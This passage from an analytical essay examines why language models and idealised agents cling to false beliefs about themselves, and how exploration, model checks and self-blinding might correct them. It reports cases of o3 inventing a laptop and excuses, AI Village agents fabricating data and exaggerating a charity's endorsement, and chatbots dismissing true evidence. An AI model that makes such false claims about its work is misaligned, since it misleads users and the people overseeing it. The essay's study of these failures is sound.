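| Strong prior and reasonable suspicion | Evidence from a source the model has no reason to distrust |
| Improvised character | A change of scene, with or without new evidence |
| Training for satisfying answers | A sign that a different answer would now satisfy |
| Belief protected against all evidence | Nothing |

### o3 and its laptop

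The research group Transluce tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 before its release. In April 2025, Transluce reported that o3 often claimed to have done things it could not do, and justified these claims when challenged. In 71 transcripts, o3 said it had run code on its own laptop, though it couldn't run code in these tests.

In one conversation, o3 gave the user what it called a large prime number and said it had checked the number with a program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a mistake in copying the program's output. The user asked for the original number, and o3 replied that it had closed the program and lost the number. These excuses left the user nothing to check, though someone who had run a program might have said the same.

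o3 may have had no way to look up what it had done. Transluce noted that OpenAI's system discarded the model's private reasoning after each turn, so o3 had to account for work it could no longer see.

In an online discussion, one commenter argued that stories like these are improvisation rather than strategic lying. o3 had told the commenter that it spent a weekend reading some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. The commenter reasoned that nobody would believe this, and that o3 would gain nothing if somebody did, since users prefer a quick answer. But a person with the same documents could have said it truthfully. Another participant added that a chatbot continues a written conversation between a user and an assistant, and that there was no record of how such an assistant talks before chatbots existed, so the model bases the assistant's lines on how people talk.

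The commenter conceded that the argument is weaker for the laptop, because a user who believed in the laptop might trust o3's figures more. A third participant rejected the whole argument, reasoning that if a second model graded o3's answers during training and could not check what o3 said about its methods, claims of thorough work would earn better grades and o3 would learn to make them.

A habit that was rewarded in training can persist where it gains nothing, which answers the point about gain but does not establish that o3's training worked this way. The two explanations could also both be true, if o3 learned the stories from human writing and training favoured those that sound diligent. If o3 were only improvising, it should sometimes tell stories that make it look lazy, such as having skimmed the documents on a bus. The copying mistake isn't a clear example of this, because o3 admitted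 to it only to save a bigger claim.

Neither explanation requires o3 to believe that it owns a laptop. However, the first commenter said o3 might be confused about whether it was human, which would be a false hypothesis about itself.

### Agents that keep notes

o3 also took part in the AI Village, a project in which models from several companies have their own computers, share a group chat and work on goals such as organising an event. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, reports that after dozens to hundreds of hours with each of 16 models, the project's staff had not noticed one stating an intention to lie in its reasoning and then lying. They had seen many falsehoods that suited the model telling them.

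o3 insisted that it had a phone and could call venues for the team. On another occasion, people watching the project urged the agents to vote on whether o3 should stay in charge, and o3 announced that it had won without checking the votes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 checked them and found that nine of the 13 were against o3. o3 stepped down, but later made similar claims about other things.

o3's notes suggest how a model could come to believe its own inventions. When o3 couldn't find the data it needed, it sometimes made up plausible data to use in the meantime. The system compresses an agent's notes over time, and Tekofsky suspects that o3 then forgets which entries are fake. If so, o3 would later be relying on a record it had no particular reason to doubt, which is reasonable behaviour even though the record is wrong.

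A group of Claude agents built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the charity Heifer International turned it down twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 recorded both the refusal and Sonnet's claim in its notes. Over tens of emails to other charities, Opus exaggerated the claim until it was saying that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

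Tekofsky calls this doublethink, but it doesn't meet the definition of a protected belief because Opus never explained the refusal away. The refusal stayed in its notes but didn't affect its emails. In a later campaign for a puzzle game, most of the agents were truthful at first and drifted into making things up after five to ten emails, much as Kumaran and colleagues' models relied on their own visible answers. When Sonnet 3.7 made up figures for the game's popularity, it wrote in its reasoning only that it needed such figures to demonstrate relevance. This is consistent with a model producing what a persuasive email usually contains.

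Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to protecting a belief about itself. When it failed to press buttons correctly, it blamed software faults, and it sometimes gave up on the task. It quit a game it was playing very well because it thought a fault was stopping the screen from scrolling, although there was nothing to scroll to. But software often does have faults, so the explanation was plausible, and Tekofsky does not describe anyone showing Gemini that the mistakes were its own.

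### The shopkeeper in a blue blazer

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), on 31 March Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee pointed out that she did not exist, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract in person.

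The next morning Claudius promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Eventually it noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes from that day describe a meeting, which never took place, where security staff told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop as an AI.

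The meeting was an auxiliary assumption that explained Claudius's claim to be a person as somebody else's fault, but it did not rescue the claim. If Claudius was protecting any hypothesis about itself by then, it was the hypothesis that it worked properly unless people interfered.

A strong prior does not explain the original claim well, because the instructions described Claudius as a digital agent. They also included details that suggest a human character: a name, an email address, a home office and ownership of a vending machine. Claudius had some grounds for suspicion, because it had discovered that what its operators called email was really the messaging service Slack, but this did not justify believing that it owned a blazer.

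The way the episode ended best fits the explanation that Claudius was improvising a character. Anthropic mentions no new evidence that would have changed Claudius's mind after the employees objected, and Claudius could use the date to tell a story in which its character became an AI again. Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered.

Anthropic later moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, with better tools and new instructions. *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes other mistakes, such as the model announcing that a staff member had been elected chief executive of the business, but no second identity crisis. Because so much changed at once, the improvement doesn't show what caused the first crisis.

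### Gemini and the date

A model's belief about the date is a belief about its own situation, because the date determines how outdated its knowledge is. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it refused to believe that the year was 2025.

*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* (2025) reproduces Karpathy's account. He showed the model articles, images and search results to prove it was 2025, and it accused him of generating them with AI, pointing to small details in the pictures as "dead giveaways". Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once Gemini could search, it confirmed the headlines, apologised for "gaslighting" him and wrote that its "internal clock was wrong", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe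 it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* (2025).

Gemini had some reason to be suspicious. All the evidence came through Karpathy, so Gemini could explain all of it by assuming he was playing a trick. How far the articles should have moved Gemini depends on how common it thought such tricks were. Suppose it was 90% sure that the year was 2024, and that half the users who argued about the date in 2025 would send convincing articles. If only one user in a thousand would forge such articles in 2024, the articles have a Bayes factor of 500 against 2024, and Gemini's confidence should have fallen to about 2%. If one in ten would, the factor is only 5, and Gemini should have stayed 64% sure.

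Training may have taught Gemini to expect tricks. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025), Alice Blair speculates that Google trained it so heavily on evaluations that it came to see them everywhere. A commenter on another post wondered whether the behavior came partly from training against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker takes over a model by planting text for it to read. Learning to resist this could make a model doubt strange but true reports.

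The initial 90% confidence is harder to justify. People always use a model after its training data ends, so its estimate of the current date should be later than anything in that data.

Gemini's reversal is evidence that it wasn't dogmatic, since a dogmatic agent would have dismissed the search results too. It accepted the evidence when it came from a source Karpathy didn't control, as a reasonably suspicious agent would. A wish to please him might explain its gushing apology, but not its long refusal beforehand. The test was imperfect because Karpathy thought he might have been using an early version with outdated instructions.

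With other users, Gemini did not always accept search results. Blair asked it to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. In its reasoning, Gemini treated the newsletter as fiction set in an imagined November 2025, partly because it thought GPT-5 was made up. In another chat, it denied in its reasoning that Gemini 3 existed. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) gives examples from February 2026. When the user asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini suggested in its reasoning that the search results were satire or came from an alternate reality. On another question, it decided that the results were almost certainly simulated and that somebody was testing it.

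Yet the answers were nearly always reasonable. Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth as head of the department, and Blair received editing suggestions with no hint that the model was treating the newsletter as fiction. A model can evidently answer questions about the present correctly even when its reasoning treats that present as hypothetical. Gemini might have done the same when it apologised to Karpathy. His account describes its replies but not its reasoning, so the reversal is firm evidence only of a change in what Gemini said.

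### ChatGPT and the capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Brian Barrett of *WIRED* asked several chatbots about the capture that day (*The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, 2026). Claude first replied that it had not happened as of the end of its training data, then searched and corrected itself. ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen" and, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* (2026), attributed the confusion to causes such as sensational headlines and misinformation on social media.

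Two days later, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. They conclude in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) that the problem was inconsistent decisions about when to search. If so, the first denial did not require a firmly held belief.

Some users still met denials months later. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (In That Howling Infinite, 2026) reproduces a long argument from April. ChatGPT claimed that it would know about such a big event if it had happened, and it kept returning to the reports it could not find. But if a model's training data ends before an event, the model will have no memory of any reports whether or not the event took place. Their absence is therefore not evidence either way (it has a Bayes factor of 1). ChatGPT considered whether its training data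 had a gap and rejected that explanation.

It also judged the evidence one-sidedly. It asked the blogger for the text of an actual article, then treated missing spaces in the byline of a BBC report as a sign of forgery, although copying text from a web page often causes such errors. It faulted an Associated Press report for internal contradictions and, in the same reply, for being "almost too coherent". A genuine report could not pass, just as the accused in Spee's witch trial was considered guilty whether afraid or calm.

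After ChatGPT said that official transcripts would help, the blogger pasted the president's State of the Union speech, which described the raid. ChatGPT called it a fabrication. Some doubt was reasonable, because anyone can forge pasted text. In *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro*, Coleman (2026) describes giving Microsoft's Copilot links to stories from the *New York Times* and the Defense Department. Copilot insisted that the sites were not real. These two cases look the most like a protected belief, because the models objected to every new kind of evidence. Neither user describes what happened when the model ran its own search, which is how Gemini's refusal ended.

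ChatGPT had earlier denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York. In May, the blogger went back and asked whether it had changed its mind. It replied that it should not have been so certain, but one message later it said that it had overcorrected and had never had evidence for reversing its position. The blogger had offered no new evidence, so ChatGPT probably backed down at first because of the question itself.

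Abe Gurko, in *ChatGPT Tried To Gaslight Me and Flamed Out* (2026), had the same argument about Mamdani, and ChatGPT eventually conceded grudgingly. When Gurko then showed it an article about their dispute, ChatGPT replied that Gurko could not publish the article because Mamdani was not the mayor. The model was not dogmatic, since it had conceded, but it relapsed too easily to have really changed its mind. However, if Gurko showed it the article in a new conversation, the model may have started again from its training data with no trace of the concession. A false belief can survive this way without any excuses, because each correction is lost when the conversation ends.

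ChatGPT made no excuse either in a case from September 2026. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode said it ran on GPT-6 and that the word "seventeen" contains three e's. It spelled the word correctly several times, and the user pointed out that there were four. ChatGPT repeated its answer without trying to explain the fourth e. Near the end it said "Alright", but when the user asked whether it now agreed, it said the answer was still three. An OpenAI employee later explained that voice mode ran on an older model, which can pass questions to a stronger one but had not done so here. In the reported exchange, the user did not challenge the false claim about GPT-6, so the video doesn't show how firmly the model held it.

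### How the stories reached the public

These stories can't be used to estimate how often models behave like this, because users have little reason to publish an exchange in which a chatbot accepts a correction. Karpathy called his exchange with Gemini his "most amusing interaction", and Tekofsky introduces the AI Village examples as hilarious. If a chatbot received a million corrections a day and refused only one in 100,000, it would still produce ten such stories daily. Transluce's 71 transcripts came from testing, so they don't give a rate for ordinary use either.

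The stories also provide little evidence of what the models represented internally. Blair saw only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, and most of the other accounts contain only the model's output. Researchers could use a probe like those of Slocum and colleagues to check whether Gemini represents "it is 2024" as true before a search and false afterwards. They could also rerun Karpathy's argument many times with the same articles, pasting them in as the user in half of the runs and returning them through the search tool in the other half. If Gemini changed its position only when the articles came through the search tool, its suspicion was about their source.

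## What can make such an agent give the belief up?

The right remedy depends on what protects the belief. Gemini accepted the date once it could run its own search, but that would not have worked on an agent that was certain it had the date right or one that refused to search.

No observation can remove a belief that the agent holds with probability 1, so somebody has to change the prior. The remedies below all assume that the agent gives the alternatives a nonzero probability.

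### Making the agent run the test

A coherent agent can have good reason to stop testing. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with two actions. The first gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The second gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 per step from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this change will never come. If each reward counts for 10% less than the one before, trying the second action on the first step raises the agent's expected reward from 0.50 to 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it then thinks there is only a 1 in 103 chance that the change is still to come. Trying again would give an expected reward of at most 0.46, less than the 0.50 from the first action, so the agent never does, even if the change comes at step 200.

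The simplest remedy is to make the agent act at random occasionally. This works badly when the benefit appears only after a long run of unfamiliar actions. An agent that tosses a coin between two actions at every step chooses the unfamiliar one ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

Optimism is a more systematic remedy. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that the evidence has not ruled out, so it would disregard the threat in the Leike–Hutter prior as long as a hypothesis that predicted more reward remained. But researchers have proved that optimism works only for limited classes of environments.

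A knowledge-seeking agent values an action by how much it expects the result to change its beliefs. Suppose it is 99% sure that any deviation from its policy will bring permanent punishment, and a single deviation would show whether this is true. The agent then expects to gain about 0.08 bits of information by deviating, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question at even odds. Following the policy never changes the 99%, so the expected gain stays the same until the agent deviates. An agent called BayesExp explores whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that slowly falls towards zero, so it will eventually deviate.

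How well a knowledge-seeking agent explores depends on how its designer defines knowledge. Aslanides compared three such agents in simulated mazes. Two valued observations they could not predict, and when he put a source of random noise next to their starting square, they stayed and watched it. The third valued changes in its beliefs and ignored the noise. In a maze without the noise source, the third agent explored 99% of the squares on average within 200 steps, while the other two explored 87% and 73%.

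### Acting on a hypothesis drawn at random

*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes an agent explore without giving it a separate preference for information. The agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. A universal agent follows each hypothesis long enough to cover nearly all the future reward it cares about.

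Suppose the forecasting program has the Leike–Hutter prior with ε = 0.01, which kept it from ever trying the fallback method. Under Thompson sampling, the program samples the punishing environment 99 times in a hundred and keeps publishing its own forecasts. About once in a hundred draws, it samples an ordinary environment, and in some of these the fallback is the best choice. The program then uses the fallback, earns a reward, and learns that it isn't punished for doing so.

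*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains why this works more generally. If the agent draws an overly optimistic hypothesis, it gets less reward than predicted and learns that the hypothesis is false. An overly pessimistic hypothesis is harder to refute, because its predictions may all come true while the agent acts on it. But eventually the agent draws a more accurate hypothesis and gets more reward than the pessimistic one predicted was possible.

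Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that this agent learns to act well in every environment in a countable set, as long as its prior gives each of them some probability:

E[V* − V] → 0

Here V is the future reward the agent can expect from its own policy in the true environment, and V* is the highest expected future reward any policy could achieve from the same position. This guarantee doesn't depend on choosing a good prior, unlike the claims for AIXI that Leike and Hutter undermined.

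The guarantee doesn't limit how long this can take, though. If the program redraws every ten days, it will take about 1,000 days on average to draw an ordinary environment when ε is 0.01, and about 27,000 years when ε is one in a million. The agent may also keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

Thompson sampling can be wasteful even with a reasonable prior. Leike and colleagues describe a set of slot machines in which one is known to pay almost the maximum, one of the unknown machines pays the maximum, and the rest pay nothing. With 100 unknown machines, a Bayesian agent that cares mostly about the near future takes the known payout, while Thompson sampling tries about 50 machines on average before it finds the best one. In Aslanides's maze, none of 50 Thompson-sampling runs found the reward within 50 steps. The agent picked a square and acted for a full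 planning period as if the reward were there, although four steps on a square were enough to be 99% sure whether it was. He used ordinary priors in these runs, so they don't show how long the method takes to overcome a dogmatic one.

### When a mistake is permanent

V* is the most value the agent can still get from its current situation, so an agent that has ruined its prospects can count as optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives the extreme case of an agent that destroys itself on the first step and gets no reward afterwards, whatever it does.

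Cohen and colleagues studied agents whose shortfall V* − V goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. Assuming that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-perfect rewards forever, they proved that for any event, such an agent will either cause it or eventually lose every recognisable chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

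The proof replaces the threat in the Leike–Hutter construction with a promise of reward. Suppose the agent tries a course of action ten times and then stops. In another computable environment, everything so far would have looked the same, but an eleventh try would bring perfect rewards forever. An agent that must do well in every computable environment therefore has to keep trying everything, including actions that can destroy it. A slightly weaker version holds for agents that only do well on average over time, and Cohen and colleagues expect the same result for Thompson sampling.

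An agent's refusal to test a belief about itself is not enough to show that it is dogmatic. One researcher wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. By the same reasoning, he and his colleagues consider it sensible for AIXI to stop exploring when a test looks too dangerous.

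If a test might be fatal, the agent can learn from somebody else's attempts. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves all exploration to a mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its requests for help dwindle toward zero. But if the mentor never uses the fallback method either, Mentee may never learn how well that method works.

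### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

More exploration may not help an agent if none of the hypotheses it considers is true. Suppose the program considers only two hypotheses about itself, that it is right on 80% of days or that it is right on a third of them, and thinks them equally likely. It is actually right on 60%. After it has been right on 600 of 1,000 days, Bayes' rule makes it almost certain that the 80% hypothesis is true, with odds of about 10¹⁹ to 1, because the other hypothesis fits the record even worse.

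A *posterior predictive check* exposes the error. The program draws a hypothesis from its posterior, simulates 1,000 days, and repeats this many times. Nearly all the simulated records have between 760 and 840 hits, and none looks like the real one. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defended such checks in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), arguing that good Bayesian statisticians update within a model but also test whether it could have produced the data, and build a new one if it could not. Testing and replacing a model goes beyond Bayes' rule, which can only move probability among hypotheses already in the set.

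The check can't help if a false hypothesis predicts the data well. The hypothesis "accurate, with a corrupt log" predicts a hit rate of about a third, so a log with 30 hits out of 100 would pass the check. The overconfident manager would also pass once their beliefs had settled.

An agent could instead switch to a rival model when the rival fits the data much better. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, the economist Cuimin Ba studied an agent that acts on its current model and changes only when the Bayes factor in favour of a competitor passes a threshold. Ba found that some false models can survive endless data even when the competitor is true. Survival depends on whether the model correctly predicts the outcomes of the actions it recommends, and on how tightly its prior is concentrated on the hypothesis that does so. A simple false model can even be harder to dislodge than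 a true one with a more spread-out prior.

Ba also found that overconfidence is more robust than underconfidence. The manager's output formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the manager's ability and the team's skill are both 1, but the manager can set the team's freedom only at 0.5, 1 or 1.5. A manager who is certain of an ability of 1.24 sets it at 1, gets an output of 2.00 and concludes that the team's skill is 0.80. The best setting for that skill is still 1, so the manager keeps it there. From then on, the false model predicts the output as well as the true one does.

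A manager who is certain that their ability is 0.76 also starts at 1, but concludes that the team's skill is 1.40 and moves to 1.5. Output drops to 1.75, which would fit a skill of 1.13, so the manager goes back to 1. With ability fixed at 0.76, no single level of skill fits both results. The true model fits both, so its lead over the manager's model grows until the manager switches to it.

The prior matters because early results can favour a rival model by chance. Suppose the overconfident manager's model gives a prior probability of one half to a team skill of 0.80, and the manager switches to a rival only if the Bayes factor in its favour reaches 20. As long as the setting stays at 1, any particular rival has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 20. If the prior probability of 0.80 is only one twentieth, there is no such guarantee. Changing the setting would test the model better, but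 the manager sees no reason to change it.

### Making excuses cost something

An agent that blames failed tests on auxiliary assumptions can commit to those assumptions before the test. If the program is 90% sure of its accuracy and puts the chance of bad data at 10%, a failure should lower its confidence to 47%. Once it has committed to the 10%, it can't avoid this drop by deciding afterwards that bad data was likely. If Millikan had fixed a rule for discarding droplets before he measured them, nobody could have suspected him of choosing the rule to suit his result.

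A long list of excuses doesn't have to protect the belief if the agent takes into account how likely each one was before the test. Suppose there are five independent faults, each with a 2% chance of spoiling the test. The chance of at least one is 9.6%, so a failure leaves the program 46% sure of its accuracy, however well one of the five seems to fit. To save the belief, the agent would need a fault that was likely beforehand or one that would be expected to produce some peculiar feature of the failure. Checking the suspected fault separately is better still, as Chadwick did with Pettersson's observers.

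However, nobody can list every auxiliary assumption in advance. Astronomers had not allowed for Neptune before Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. An agent can reserve some probability for faults it has not thought of, but if it treats them all as one permanent fault, it can use that fault to explain away any failure.

### Asking a copy that does not know

Unlike a person, a language model can put the same question to a copy of itself that lacks some piece of information. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model. The models made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, in 520 prompts that varied the person's race and gender. The researchers compared each answer with the one the model gave when the prompt omitted those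 details.

The table shows the average gap between the two answers, on a scale where a gap of 1 means the odds of "yes" differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| What the model received | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| "Ignore race and gender" | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| "Decide as if you didn't know" | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| A copy's answer without those details | below 3.85 | below 1.34 |

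The instructions reduced some of the models' favouritism towards particular groups but moved individual answers further from what the models would have decided without the information. The copy's answer brought the answers closer to those decisions and left no significant bias for or against any group.

The models rarely consulted a copy unless the instructions gave them a reason to. GPT-4.1 consulted one in 3% of cases with no instruction about bias and in 35% when asked to decide as if it didn't know. The results in the last row therefore come from tests in which the researchers supplied the copy's answer.

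In a second experiment, both models judged 60 disputes between the user and somebody else, and usually sided with the user. When GPT-4.1 saw the verdict of a copy of itself that did not know which side was the user's, it followed that verdict 83% of the time if the verdict favoured the user and 76% of the time if it did not. Christian and Mazor conclude that some of the flattery was deliberate, since the model sometimes overruled an unbiased answer it had seen.

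Neither experiment tested a belief about the model itself, but the method suits cases where a model is defending its own earlier claim. A copy of o3 that saw the proof that a number was not prime, but not the earlier claim to have checked the number with a program, would have no such claim to defend. Kumaran and colleagues got a similar effect by hiding a model's first answer from it. A copy can't correct an error that comes from training, though, so a second Gemini without a search tool would probably also have doubted that it was 2025.

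### Correcting an agent's notes

Hiding an earlier claim is harder when the agent depends on its notes to remember what it has done. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrite a short memory after every step, using the old memory and the latest observation. In one run of a science game, the memory placed the agent in a bathroom and recorded an unknown substance in a metal pot. The next observation showed a kitchen and an empty pot. The agent corrected its location in the memory but kept the record of the substance.

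The agent kept the false claim about the pot through several more observations of an empty pot. The claim then became vague and disappeared, without the agent ever recording that the pot was empty. The claim about location, a self-hypothesis, became wrong again after the correction. The agent offered no excuse for either error, so this looks more like careless copying than a protected belief. The researchers picked out this single run afterwards, so it can't show how common such errors are.

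Choi and colleagues also tried four additions to the memory's training. Learning to predict a reward signal that marked finished subtasks helped most. On unfamiliar tasks, it raised the average score in the science game from 45.2 to 49.0 and the success rate in a household game from 92.5% to 95.5%. Training the agent to react less to changes in its old memory helped almost as much. Training it to match the meaning of a reference memory lowered both scores. Using all four additions together was worse than using either of the best two alone.

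These scores don't show that the agents corrected more false claims, because the researchers did not count such corrections across the different kinds of training. The agents used the same trained parameters to write notes and choose actions, so better choices of action alone could explain the gains. Choi and colleagues also point out that an agent could lose its false memories by forgetting everything, including what it needs.

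### The cost of openness

An agent that gives up beliefs too easily has a similar problem. Suppose it holds 100 beliefs, 90 of them true, and people challenge all of them. If it gives in to 80% of challenges regardless of their merit, it loses eight false beliefs and 72 true ones. Researchers have, for example, talked language models out of believing that the Earth is round. Training a model to concede more often might stop its stories about laptops but also make it easier to talk out of true beliefs.

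Lakatos thought scientists should sometimes keep a theory despite evidence against it, because even good theories face unexplained results from the start. One of his examples was William Prout's 1815 proposal that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5. Prout's defenders blamed impure samples, but better purification did not bring the weight to a whole number. In the twentieth century, chemists learned that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37, which chemical methods of the time could not separate. Prout's defenders were right to suspect the samples, although they were wrong about the kind of impurity.

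The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos set no time limit, so his advice could excuse holding on to a theory forever. An agent can set its own limit by working out in advance how many failures it could reasonably blame on the tests, given how much it doubts them.
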